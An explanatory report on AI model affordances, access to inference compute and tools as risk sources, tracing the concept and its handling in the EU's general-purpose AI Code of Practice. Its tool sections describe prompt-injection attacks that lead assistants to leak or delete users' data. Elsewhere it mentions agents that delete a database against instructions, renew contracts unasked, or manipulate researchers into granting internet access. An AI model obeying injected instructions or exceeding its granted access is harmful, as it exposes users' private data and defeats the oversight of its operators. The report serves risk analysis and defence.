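# Model affordances and context as sources of AI risk, including access to computing power

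## What is a model affordance, and how does it differ from a capability?

An AI model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training, and an architecture, the fixed plan by which a computer combines the weights with an input to produce an output. Its owner can copy the weights and run them on any suitable hardware. A language model that is good at writing software can have very different effects depending on where it is used, even though its weights stay the same. In a chat window, it receives a person's question and returns text, and nothing further happens unless the person acts on the answer. On a programmer's computer with a command line, the text it returns can be an instruction that the machine carries out, such as deleting a folder or installing a program. On a company's network, it might have passwords to the payroll, the customer database and the cloud account,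 with a thousand copies running at once.

The model's affordances differ between these settings. An affordance is a resource or opportunity that lets a model act on the world in a given setting, such as internet access, a tool, a password or computing power. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, even if it never does it. Capabilities come mainly from training, while affordances come from whoever puts the model to use, who can add or remove them in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. For example, a model able to write a threatening letter may decline almost every request for one.

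Capabilities, propensities and affordances can all contribute to harm, so writers on regulation group them as risk sources, meaning factors that, alone or with others, might give rise to a risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, defines the term in nearly the same words and lists affordances alongside capabilities and propensities. A model's socio-technical context, meaning the people, organisations, software and surroundings in which it works, also matters to risk.

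A bare model only turns input into output, so developers surround it with a harness, software that runs the model's tool calls, manages its memory and controls when it stops. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are word fragments, and every token requires computation. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. A developer can cap it with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. A thousand copies working on the company network need roughly a thousand times the inference compute of one.

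### The word before AI

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford", and set out the idea most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He used it to mean what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill, which depends on the animal as much as on the environment. An adult can sit on a step one metre high, for example, but a crawling infant can neither sit on it nor climb it. Norman explains in *Affordances and Design* that Gibson's affordances need not be visible, known or desirable, and that some are dangerous.

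Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), where its meaning narrowed. A designer cares less about which actions are possible than about which ones the user perceives as possible. In Norman's example, every computer screen affords touching, but only some screens respond. He later wrote that he should have said "perceived affordance". By the end of the century, the two meanings had become confused. In *Affordances* (2000), McGrenere and Ho wrote that the concept was popular among researchers in human-computer interaction but not well understood, and they pointed to ambiguity in Norman's original definition.

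The sense current in AI safety is closer to Gibson's. A password that an administrator left in a file and forgot is an affordance for an agent on that machine, whether or not anyone notices it. But Gibson thought it essential that an affordance depend on the creature's abilities, so that a step is a seat only for a creature that can sit. Writers on AI drop this requirement and count a command line or an internet connection as an affordance even for a model too weak to use it. An inspector can therefore list the affordances of a deployment without first finding out what the model can do, but the list alone is not enough to determine which effects are possible.

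### The chain from harm back to training

The definition of affordance used for AI comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. To work out what an AI auditor would need to inspect, they started with the effects of AI systems on the world and worked backwards through the causes. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its value depends on whether it identifies the right causal links.

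Suppose an AI agent deleted the customer database on a company network while working through a request to tidy up old records. The nearest cause of the loss is a behaviour, meaning an action the system actually produced, together with the context in which it did so. The behaviour here was sending the delete command, and the context included the request.

The command took effect because of the affordances available to the agent. It had a password that permitted deletion, a connection to the database server, and a harness that executed what the model wrote. If any one of these had been missing, the same output would have been harmless text. The behaviour also depended on the model's capabilities and propensities. The model could write a valid delete command, and in these circumstances it tended to send one rather than stop and ask. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability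 and propensity with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It usually refused requests for harmful content but was able to produce it, as users showed when they persuaded it to comply.

A model's capabilities and propensities arise from its mechanistic structure, the algorithms that the network implements internally, which learning produces. Most learning happens when developers adjust the weights, first in a long pretraining phase on a large body of text and then in shorter rounds of fine-tuning. Learning here also includes in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or documents in its input while the weights stay fixed. Learning depends in turn on the training data and on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the training algorithms use it.

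The remaining links are human decisions and arrangements: the design of the training run and the deployment, security, and the institutions that govern all of these. Two of them directly affect a system's affordances, since deployment design determines which ones it is meant to have and weak security lets it gain others by accident.

Computing power therefore appears at two points in the chain that leads to harm. It is an input to training, far from the harm, and more of it tends to produce a model that can do more in every setting. It is also an affordance, close to the harm. Sharkey and colleagues give root access to a supercomputing cluster, meaning full administrator rights over it, as an example of an excessive affordance for a system still in training. Such access doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives the model far more computing power to use.

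Besides tools, their list of what determines a system's affordances includes how many people it interacts with, how deeply it is integrated into other systems, its interfaces to software and machinery, the guardrails that block some of its inputs or outputs, and how developers train it. While a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its outputs affect almost nothing outside the training process, even as its capabilities grow. But a model that trains on data from its own interactions with people or the internet already has real affordances before any release. They conclude that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances, and that auditors should look at the affordances themselves.

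### What a system could do and what it can do now

The word "capability" is ambiguous. A pianist on a desert island can play the piano in the sense of having the skill, but not in the sense of having a piano to play. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever else the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position.

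A chatbot that is stored but not running on any machine has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but no contextual capability. Similarly, a system that could browse the web but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. The authors illustrate reachable capabilities with arithmetic. They suggest that GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it could find a calculator page and get the sum right.

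Set notation shows how the definitions are related. B(A) is the set of behaviours that a system can produce with affordances A, and A₀ is the set of affordances it has now.

- Contextual capabilities are B(A₀).
- Reachable capabilities are the union of B(A) over A₀ and every A that the system could bring about starting from A₀.
- Absolute capabilities are the union of B(A) over every conceivable A.

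Each set contains the one before it. Giving the system a new password enlarges A₀ and therefore the contextual capabilities. It does not change the absolute capabilities, because the union already included the case in which the system had that password. Further training changes B itself.

Suppose the model in the opening example can move money out of the company's accounts if it has the right access. Moving the money is then an absolute capability in all three settings. It is not a contextual capability in the chat window, where the model can at most explain the steps to a reader. On the programmer's computer, it may not be a contextual capability either if the machine has no link to the bank, but it could well be reachable, because an agent with a command line can search the disk and may find a saved login. On the company network, it is a contextual capability from the start because the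 model already has the payroll password.

The thousand copies fit this scheme less well, because a set shows only whether a behaviour is possible, not how fast or how often it happens. If a job is too long for one copy to finish in time, extra copies add a new behaviour to the set. If one copy could do the job anyway, the other 999 leave the set unchanged, though doing the job faster and more often may matter a great deal to the victim.

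Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can vary while the other stays fixed. This is sound as a definition, and the three settings support it. In practice, however, Sharkey and colleagues expect the two to become linked at high levels of capability. A very capable model is more likely to end up with affordances that nobody intended, because it is a more attractive target for thieves and may be better able to copy itself out of its developer's control. It may also get more out of the same affordances. In their example, a dangerous system's only outside contact is a single terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are tiny, but its reachable capabilities are large if it can manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. The terminal looks safe if only contextual capabilities are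 considered, but may be unsafe once reachable capabilities are included, depending on the model.

The border between capability and affordance is also less clear than the example of identical weights suggests. The paper analyses the whole AI system, which includes the model, its standing instructions, the prompts that link one model's output to another's input, and any database from which the software retrieves text for the model to read. Changing these can change the system's absolute capabilities. If a developer pastes the manual for a piece of attack software into the instructions, the system may learn to use that software, which the paper counts as a growth in absolute capabilities. If the same manual is on a website that the model can look up, the system's reachable capabilities grow instead. The harness is also split between the two categories, since the programs that pass outputs between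 models count towards affordances, while the prompts that go with them count towards capabilities. The three systems in the opening example therefore have the same absolute capabilities only if they also have the same instructions and documents, and the company network probably supplies documents of its own.

Nobody can fully measure a model's absolute capability, because a tester can try only so many prompts and tools. Success shows that the model can produce a behaviour, while failure may mean only that the tester did not find the right conditions. Evaluators therefore spend effort on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do during testing. Propensities are even harder to measure, because a claim about tendencies requires a representative sample of settings, whereas one demonstration is enough to establish a capability. Affordances are the easiest of the three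 to inspect, at least where the operator keeps good records, because a person granted most of them.

### How later authors use the idea

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, built their work on loss of control around affordances mainly because affordances are easy to inspect. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The researchers would have preferred to start from capabilities and propensities, which they call intrinsic factors, but found no agreement on which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control, what smaller skills make up each capability, or at what level each becomes dangerous. There is disagreement, for instance, on whether a system would need to be able to copy itself.

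So they turned to three extrinsic factors: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context covers both where a system is used and what it is used for. An army might use one system to transcribe archival documents and another to help select targets, with very different stakes. They kept the 2023 definition of affordances and added examples. Access to email infrastructure lets a system use whatever ability it has to communicate with outsiders. A system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

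Permissions are a system's authorisations to use its capabilities through its affordances. A system might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, or it might have permission to publish posts but no access to the site. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) applies both concepts to a multiple-choice test about handling classified information. For the wrong answers, it lists the access and permissions an AI system would need to carry them out. One wrong answer, in which the system blindly applies top-secret markings to unmarked lines, depends on particular permissions that an operator could withhold.

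How much a permission adds to the analysis depends on how it is enforced. If software blocks the forbidden action, a missing permission has much the same effect as a missing affordance. If the permission exists only as an instruction, compliance depends on the model's propensity to obey. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. The instruction did not remove the system's affordance to delete the database.

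Some writers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, counts an agent's components and design as affordances, including its tools, memory, access controls and even its language model. It uses "capabilities" for the actions the agent can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or searching the internet. Sharkey and colleagues would call these contextual capabilities, and they are close to what Gibson meant by an affordance. Defining capabilities as actions is useful because many different tools allow the same action, so a list of actions is shorter and more stable than a list of tools. But "the agent has gained a capability" could then mean either that someone retrained the model or that someone gave it a login, and these call for different remedies. This report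 uses "capability" to refer to the model and "affordance" to refer to what its setting makes available.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) presents a more recent scheme that doesn't use the word "affordance". In this scheme, capability, autonomy and access together give an AI system the potential for consequential action in the outside world. Access is close to affordance as defined above. Autonomy is the extent to which a system can select and carry out actions with little human intervention. The paper distinguishes the freedom an operator grants from how reliably the system uses it, since an agent may have broad permissions and still fail at long tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that identical models can have different risk profiles, as in the opening example, if one is in an isolated test environment and the other has tools and users. They add that even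 a text-only interface gives indirect influence when people rely on what they read. For agents that use tools, they argue that the right thing to assess is often the whole deployment: model, controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and environment.

Schemes of this kind are lists of conditions. They do not yield a probability of harm, and their authors are plain about it. Stix and colleagues offer no quantitative estimate of risk. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the plus signs in "capability + autonomy + access" denote a combination and not a sum. Their longer version does look like a formula:

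Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here Π is the potential for consequential autonomous action, C is capability, A is autonomy, X is external access, P is persistence (how long and how continuously the system operates), and S is strategic competence (the ability to anticipate and adapt to the responses of others). The paper specifies neither the function g nor a scale for the result, and it does not assume that every factor must be high or that raising one always raises the danger. For example, a person with harmful aims can do serious damage with a system that has little autonomy. Without g, we cannot use the formula to compare the danger of a stronger model in a chat window with that of a weaker one on a company network.

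## How did EU rules come to name computing power as a source of risk?

Companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU have to judge such combinations with or without a formula. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

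The Act has no comparable figure for the computing power that runs a finished model. It left the sources of systemic risk to a code of practice, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to write it. Three of their four working groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which announced the last draft before the final text.

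### The wording through four versions

The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the finished code, but the final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), appeared only in July. All four versions sort the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and a broader group that begins with affordances. Computing power and scalability (roughly, how far a model's work can grow in volume) were not in that broader group at first.

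| Version | Heading of the broader group | Computing power | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Model affordances and socio-technical context | Absent from the list | Among the capabilities |
| Second draft | Model affordances and deployment context | In this group, "e.g. increasing speed of operations" | Among the capabilities |
| Third draft | Model affordances and contextual factors | In this group, same example | In this group |
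| Final text | Model affordances and other systemic risk sources | In this group, same example | In this group |

The first list was probably based on the AI Act. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists influences on systemic risk, including a model's access to tools, novel or combined modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text and images), release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails. The first draft includes all of these in nearly the same words. Neither the recital nor the draft's list mentions the computing power used to run a model. The draft's mention of scalability also seems to come from the Act. Annex XIII, which gives criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, includes autonomy, scalability and adaptability to new tasks as things for capability evaluations to assess. The draft lists the same three together under "dangerous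 model capabilities".

The first draft mentioned computing power elsewhere, in its rules on testing. Companies were to give evaluators enough of it to examine a model properly. They were also to use it, along with fine-tuning and better prompts, to bring out the model's full capabilities. So the drafters accepted that computing power could change test results, but they had not yet listed it as something that could make a model more dangerous in use.

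That changed five weeks later, after 354 survey responses to the first draft. In the second draft, the entry on access to tools also covers access to computing power and to physical systems such as critical infrastructure. In a note on their changes to the taxonomy, the drafters wrote that the main one was to publish the considerations they had used to select systemic risks. They had also clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves, and they removed the word "dangerous" from the heading above them. The note does not mention computing power. The drafters left scalability where it was, so the second draft lists a model's speed and its ability to scale in different categories.

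The third draft moved scalability from the capabilities to the affordances and added examples of what it makes possible: "high-volume data processing, rapid inference, or parallelisation" (doing many pieces of work at once). All of these take computing power, and "rapid inference" is hard to tell apart from the "speed of operations" in the entry above it. The draft also moved modalities from the affordances to the capabilities, as the ability to process several kinds of input. It added the ability to use tools as a capability and kept access to tools as an affordance. These changes separate what a model can do from what its setting provides more consistently than before. In their note, the drafters said only that they had "refined" the section and added descriptions and examples for clarity.

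None of these notes gives a reason for adding computing power or for moving scalability. The drafters may have given one in the explainer or the answers to common questions that they published alongside the third draft.

A recital comes closest to explaining why the rules name computing power. In the second draft, its version asks companies to consider how others might build a model into larger systems, but does not mention computing power. The third draft adds the computing power used to run the finished model and says that it matters to the model's "capabilities and safeguards". Samwald and colleagues changed the explanation in the final text, which says that computing resources matter for the model's "effects", for example because they can change how well safety and security measures work.

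Repetition is one way this could happen. If a filter misses one in every thousand harmful outputs, a person who makes ten attempts a day gets one past it about every three months. With the same model and filter, a person with the computing power for 10,000 attempts a day gets about ten past it daily.

The word "effects" fits the list better than "capabilities" did, because the third draft described computing power as important to a model's capabilities but placed it in a different group of risk sources from them. The drafters may have changed the word for this reason, or they may have wanted a broader one. They knew that computing power affects performance, since their glossary defines a scaling law as a relationship between performance and variables such as the computing resources used "in training or inference".

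### What the final list contains

The first draft described sources of risk as elements that "give rise to risks". The final glossary requires only that a factor "might" give rise to risks, so a factor can be listed before anyone has shown that it caused harm.

The list includes 14 capabilities, among them offensive cyber skills, long-range planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The 10 propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to make things up, lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. The 13 entries in the broader group begin with access to tools, computing power and physical systems, followed by scalability. The rest concern how a company releases and secures a model, who uses and oversees it, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. Samwald and colleagues describe all of these as potential sources of risk and say the list is not exhaustive,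 so a company cannot dismiss a factor just because it is missing.

Only some entries in the broader group are affordances as this report uses the term. A lack of explainability, for instance, is closer to a property of the model, and the balance between attackers and defenders is a fact about the world. The Code does not mark which entries are affordances and which are "other" sources, but the entry on computing power is clearly an affordance because it concerns access.

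Tools and physical systems are each listed under capabilities, for a model's skill in using them, and under affordances, for its access to them. Computing power is listed only under affordances. Two models may use the same extra hour of computing very differently, but the list has no entry for that difference.

Under the legal definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so computing power cannot create one on its own, even though it is on this list. The safety chapter covers computing power only when it adds to the risk from a model that is already among the most advanced. A small, outdated model running on an enormous cluster could do real harm by flooding websites with spam, but it would fall outside the chapter.

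### What a signatory has to do with the list

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a chat model with a modest token budget. It also plans to sell the same model, with the same weights, as an agent that has a command line, can run overnight and has a hundred times the token budget.

Before the release, the company has to identify the systemic risks that stem from the model. It must always include four: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify any others, it lists candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and decides on that basis which are systemic. The formal purpose of the list of sources is to support this step. The company then develops scenarios for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

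Although the chapter applies to models and not to the systems built from them, the recital on computing resources largely brings the overnight agent within its reach. In the recital, signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available at inference time, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The company should be able to foresee its own product plan. It may know much less about what a customer does with the model, and less still if it lets people download the weights.

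The company's tests must also reflect the plan. Samwald and colleagues require testers to draw out as much as they can from the model, for example by adjusting "test-time compute" (another name for inference compute), rate limits, tools and the harness. At a minimum, the tests must match what a relevant attacker could draw out of the model and how the company expects people to use it. The examples given for expected use are equivalent tools and scaffolding (another word for the harness), but not computing power. Still, a test with one hundredth of the agent's token budget would be a poor match for the agent. Testers must also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

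Suppose the company thinks of the agent only after it has released the chat model. Signatories have to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. A company could commit to a new test whenever it raises the token budget tenfold or connects the model to a new kind of tool. If the results are worrying, it has to broaden the assessment or do a full one.

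The drafters did explain the trigger points. In the third draft, they introduced several ways to define test milestones during development, such as the moment before a model gains network, internet or hardware access. They wanted to take account of technical developments and keep the Code "future-proof". Inference compute was added as an example only in the final text, and using it is optional. Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to describe and justify them, but it could rely on time and training compute alone. It would then need some other reason to reassess a model when the token budget increases.

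Computing power matters less when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, the company must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and it may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The second draft was more open, allowing tiers based only on harmful scenarios or on the expected scale and type of use. Under the final text, a company could recognise computing power as a source of risk and still use tiers that do not refer to it. Two other requirements partly make up for this: the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, which computing power can affect, and it must leave a safety margin for possible changes in the sources of risk.

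Affordances matter again if the company wants to avoid repeating work. It may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment, and it then no longer needs independent outside evaluators. Three conditions apply:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
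- No known difference in characteristics, including affordances, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

If the company ran the benchmarks in the chat window, the overnight agent would easily pass the benchmark condition because the weights are identical, but it could still fail on affordances. Under the glossary, versions of a model "with access to different tools" can count as different versions, so identical weights don't necessarily make two versions the same. The glossary gives no similar example for versions that differ in computing power.

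In the third draft, this exemption covered only models derived directly from one that had already passed, for instance by fine-tuning, and the drafters warned that an overly broad definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final version no longer requires direct derivation, so the exemption depends more on comparing the models' characteristics.

Finally, the company has to send the EU's AI Office a report describing the model's affordances, the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems, and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for safety would no longer hold. A careful report on the chat model might list a large increase in the token budget as one of these conditions. After the release, the company has to keep gathering information about the model's affordances as well as its capabilities.

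### How far the rules bind

These duties apply only to companies that have signed the Code. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting obligations under the AI Act. Those obligations concern providers of the most advanced models, among which the statement includes OpenAI's o3. The European Commission also expects the safety chapter to be relevant to only a small number of companies.

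The Act's obligations are binding and took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, calls the Code the default and straightforward means of showing compliance. Samwald and colleagues note, however, that following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties.

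A company that has not signed the Code must still assess systemic risks and their sources, and must show in some other way that it has done so. Article 55 does not specify which sources to consider. The Commission could argue that a serious assessment has to include inference compute, and could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but the Code, which explicitly names computing power as a source of risk, is voluntary.

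The Code's text may also change. In the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs described the Code as a possible bridge to a formal European standard and recommended reviewing it every two years, with faster updates in an emergency. If the two years run from July 2025, the first regular review would fall in the summer of 2027.

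## What do tools and integration add to a model's risk?

Access to tools is the first affordance on the Code's list. A tool is a function that other software carries out when a model requests it, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. Integration is broader and covers every way a model's output feeds into other systems. If a personnel system automatically rejects the applicants that a model ranks lowest, the model affects people's lives without calling any tools. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend checking how a failure could cascade through connected systems, including those that contain no AI.

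### How a tool call works

Suppose a developer connects an assistant to a company's accounts, and an employee asks which invoices are overdue. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the software then goes through a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the employee's question and a list of tools, with the form of the inputs each one accepts.
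2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search for unpaid invoices past their due date. Then it stops.
3. The harness reads the request, runs the search and collects the result.
4. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again, with the request and the result added at the end.
5. The model either writes another request, which takes the process back to step 3, or writes its answer, which ends the loop.

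The model sees only a tool's description and result, not the program behind it, and never runs anything itself. A request to delete the accounts is therefore only text at step 2. It takes effect at step 3, with whatever access the harness has, unless a check between the two steps stops it. The harness doesn't provide this protection automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it.

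Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The model can call these tools several times, up to a fixed limit, before the developer's software receives anything, so the developer cannot check each request as it is made.

How much a model can do with a tool also depends on its training, so two tools that give the same access can differ in how much they add to its abilities. For common operations such as running commands, editing files and controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes standard tool descriptions and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. The company reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better when using them.

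### What each kind of tool adds

Tools for reading give a model information that was not in its training data, such as today's prices or a customer's file. They also expose it to text written by strangers. A web page might tell any AI assistant reading it to email the customer's file to an attacker's address, and the assistant might do it. The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack "prompt injection". Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but the harness joins everything into one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from anyone else's. In step 4 of the loop, a hostile web page arrives in the same input as the employee's question.

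Tools for writing and running code let a model cause a very wide range of effects. A tool that only sends cryptocurrency payments has one obvious danger, but a command line can do anything the computer permits, and a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. This range makes it hard to decide in advance which uses to allow.

A stored credential, such as a password or an access token, lets an agent act with someone else's authority. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but it has signed a contract nobody asked for. An employee would probably have recognised a new commitment and asked a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules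 did not cover the case.

Memory can carry a hostile instruction beyond the session in which it arrived. If the agent saves notes for later, the instruction can end up among them and affect other tasks or, where several people share the memory, other users.

An agent that can call other AI models can delegate work to them, and they may have access that it lacks. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next, or the agents can keep giving each other work until they overload a service or run up a large bill. An agent that controls physical equipment, such as laboratory instruments, robotic arms or drones, can cause harm outside computers. An operator can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but cannot restore a ruined sample or undo an injury.

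### Why combinations matter more than single tools

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction in the untrusted content, find the private data and send it to the attacker. This particular theft fails if any of the three is missing.

A single connection can supply all three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting tools to agents, and an MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through it. Willison describes an attack on the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file. It could also publish proposed changes, which an attacker could use to get the private code out.

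More often, the three parts come from different tools, each of which looks reasonable. A reviewer who approves 30 tools one at a time doesn't check the 4,060 possible sets of three among them. The route by which data leaves is also easy to overlook. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out in the address it requests, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same.

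Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't block it for users who themselves combine tools from several suppliers. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

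Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so it covers an agent that can delete records but not send anything.

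Meta claims that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. This is plausible for theft by prompt injection, as long as the boundaries hold, because the defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But boundaries such as "trustworthy senders" can fail, since an attacker may have taken over a friend's account. Meta also warns that users may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, the rule permits a coding agent that can change a company's live systems but reads only trusted data, and such an agent could still delete a database by accident.

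### An email assistant, one permission at a time

Willison and Meta both use email to illustrate the problem. Suppose an assistant starts in a chat window, where its user pastes in messages and copies out the replies. The user then gives it more access, one step at a time.

| Permission added | New failure |
|---|---|
| Read new messages | A stranger hides instructions in an email, and the assistant leaves a bank's fraud warning out of its summary. |
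| Search old messages to draft replies | A salary or a diagnosis from an old message turns up in a draft to someone else. |
| Send messages | The assistant follows a hostile email and forwards private messages to an attacker, or sends fraudulent ones to the user's friends. |
| Delete messages | The assistant destroys something the user needs, or removes the traces of an attack. |
| Open web links | The assistant follows password-reset links in the inbox and helps an attacker into the user's other accounts. |
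| Keep notes between sessions | A hostile instruction stays in the notes after the user has deleted the email it came from. |
| Pay invoices | The assistant pays a forged invoice or renews a contract that the user wanted to end. |
| Delegate to other agents | The assistant passes a hostile instruction to an agent that has access to the company's customer records. |

The first permission already brings two parts of the trifecta, because an inbox contains private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Permission to send messages adds the third, but the assistant may already have it if the mail program displays images or links that the assistant puts into its summaries.

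Giving a model new permissions can make its existing ones more dangerous. In Willison's sample attack, an email asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. If the assistant could send email but not delete it, the user might notice the messages and change the passwords in time. Deleting the messages without forwarding them would be a nuisance but would give the attacker nothing.

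Several failures in the table can happen without an attacker. For example, the assistant could put a diagnosis in the wrong draft by mistake, which could do harm if no one reads the draft before it is sent. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can cause before another independent decision. If the user must approve every outgoing message, a leak by email stops at a draft unless the user approves it by mistake. This approval doesn't stop the assistant from deleting messages or making payments, which need separate limits.

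### Two ways to catalogue the risks

A company with dozens of such assistants needs a more systematic method than analysing each one from scratch. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a long catalogue of risk sources and countermeasures for people who write safety standards or manage risks. Its entries are arranged by stage and topic, from model development and evaluation through attacks, agency and deployment to cybersecurity and effects on society. The catalogue doesn't prescribe when to use each countermeasure. Entries can overlap, and a countermeasure can also be listed as a risk source when it might not work as intended.

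The catalogue is meant to be used as a checklist, so that people are less likely to overlook a danger, but it comes with a warning that it is incomplete. It covers far more than tools. Its section on agency deals with goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion, which are mostly capabilities and propensities in this report's terms. Someone assessing the email assistant would also have to look under attacks, deployment and cybersecurity.

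*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* starts from the individual system. Its framework, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, sorts an agent's "capabilities", meaning the actions it can carry out, into three groups. Cognitive ones include planning and delegating, interaction ones include official communication and business transactions, and operational ones include running code and managing files. To write an entry in its register of risks, a company combines three things:

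- an element of the system, which can be an action, a component such as the model or its memory, or a feature of the design such as access controls
- a way of failing, which can be a failure by the agent itself, manipulation from outside, or a faulty tool or resource
- a resulting hazard, such as a data breach or a disrupted service

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives prompt injection through malicious websites as one example. The element is internet access, the way of failing is manipulation from outside, and the hazard could be any on the list. The same method would quickly produce entries for the email assistant's ability to send, delete and pay. Khoo, Foo and Lee advise companies to discard combinations that make no sense and keep only risks supported by research or real cases.

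The catalogue is better for finding dangers a company has not thought of, while the framework is better for connecting a known danger to a particular system and its controls. Neither deals easily with the trifecta. The framework attaches prompt injection to internet access, but the damage an injection does depends mainly on what else the agent can do. Khoo, Foo and Lee also hold that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an agent with ten tools for reading public web pages may well be safer than one that can only read an inbox and send email.

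### How many tools can act?

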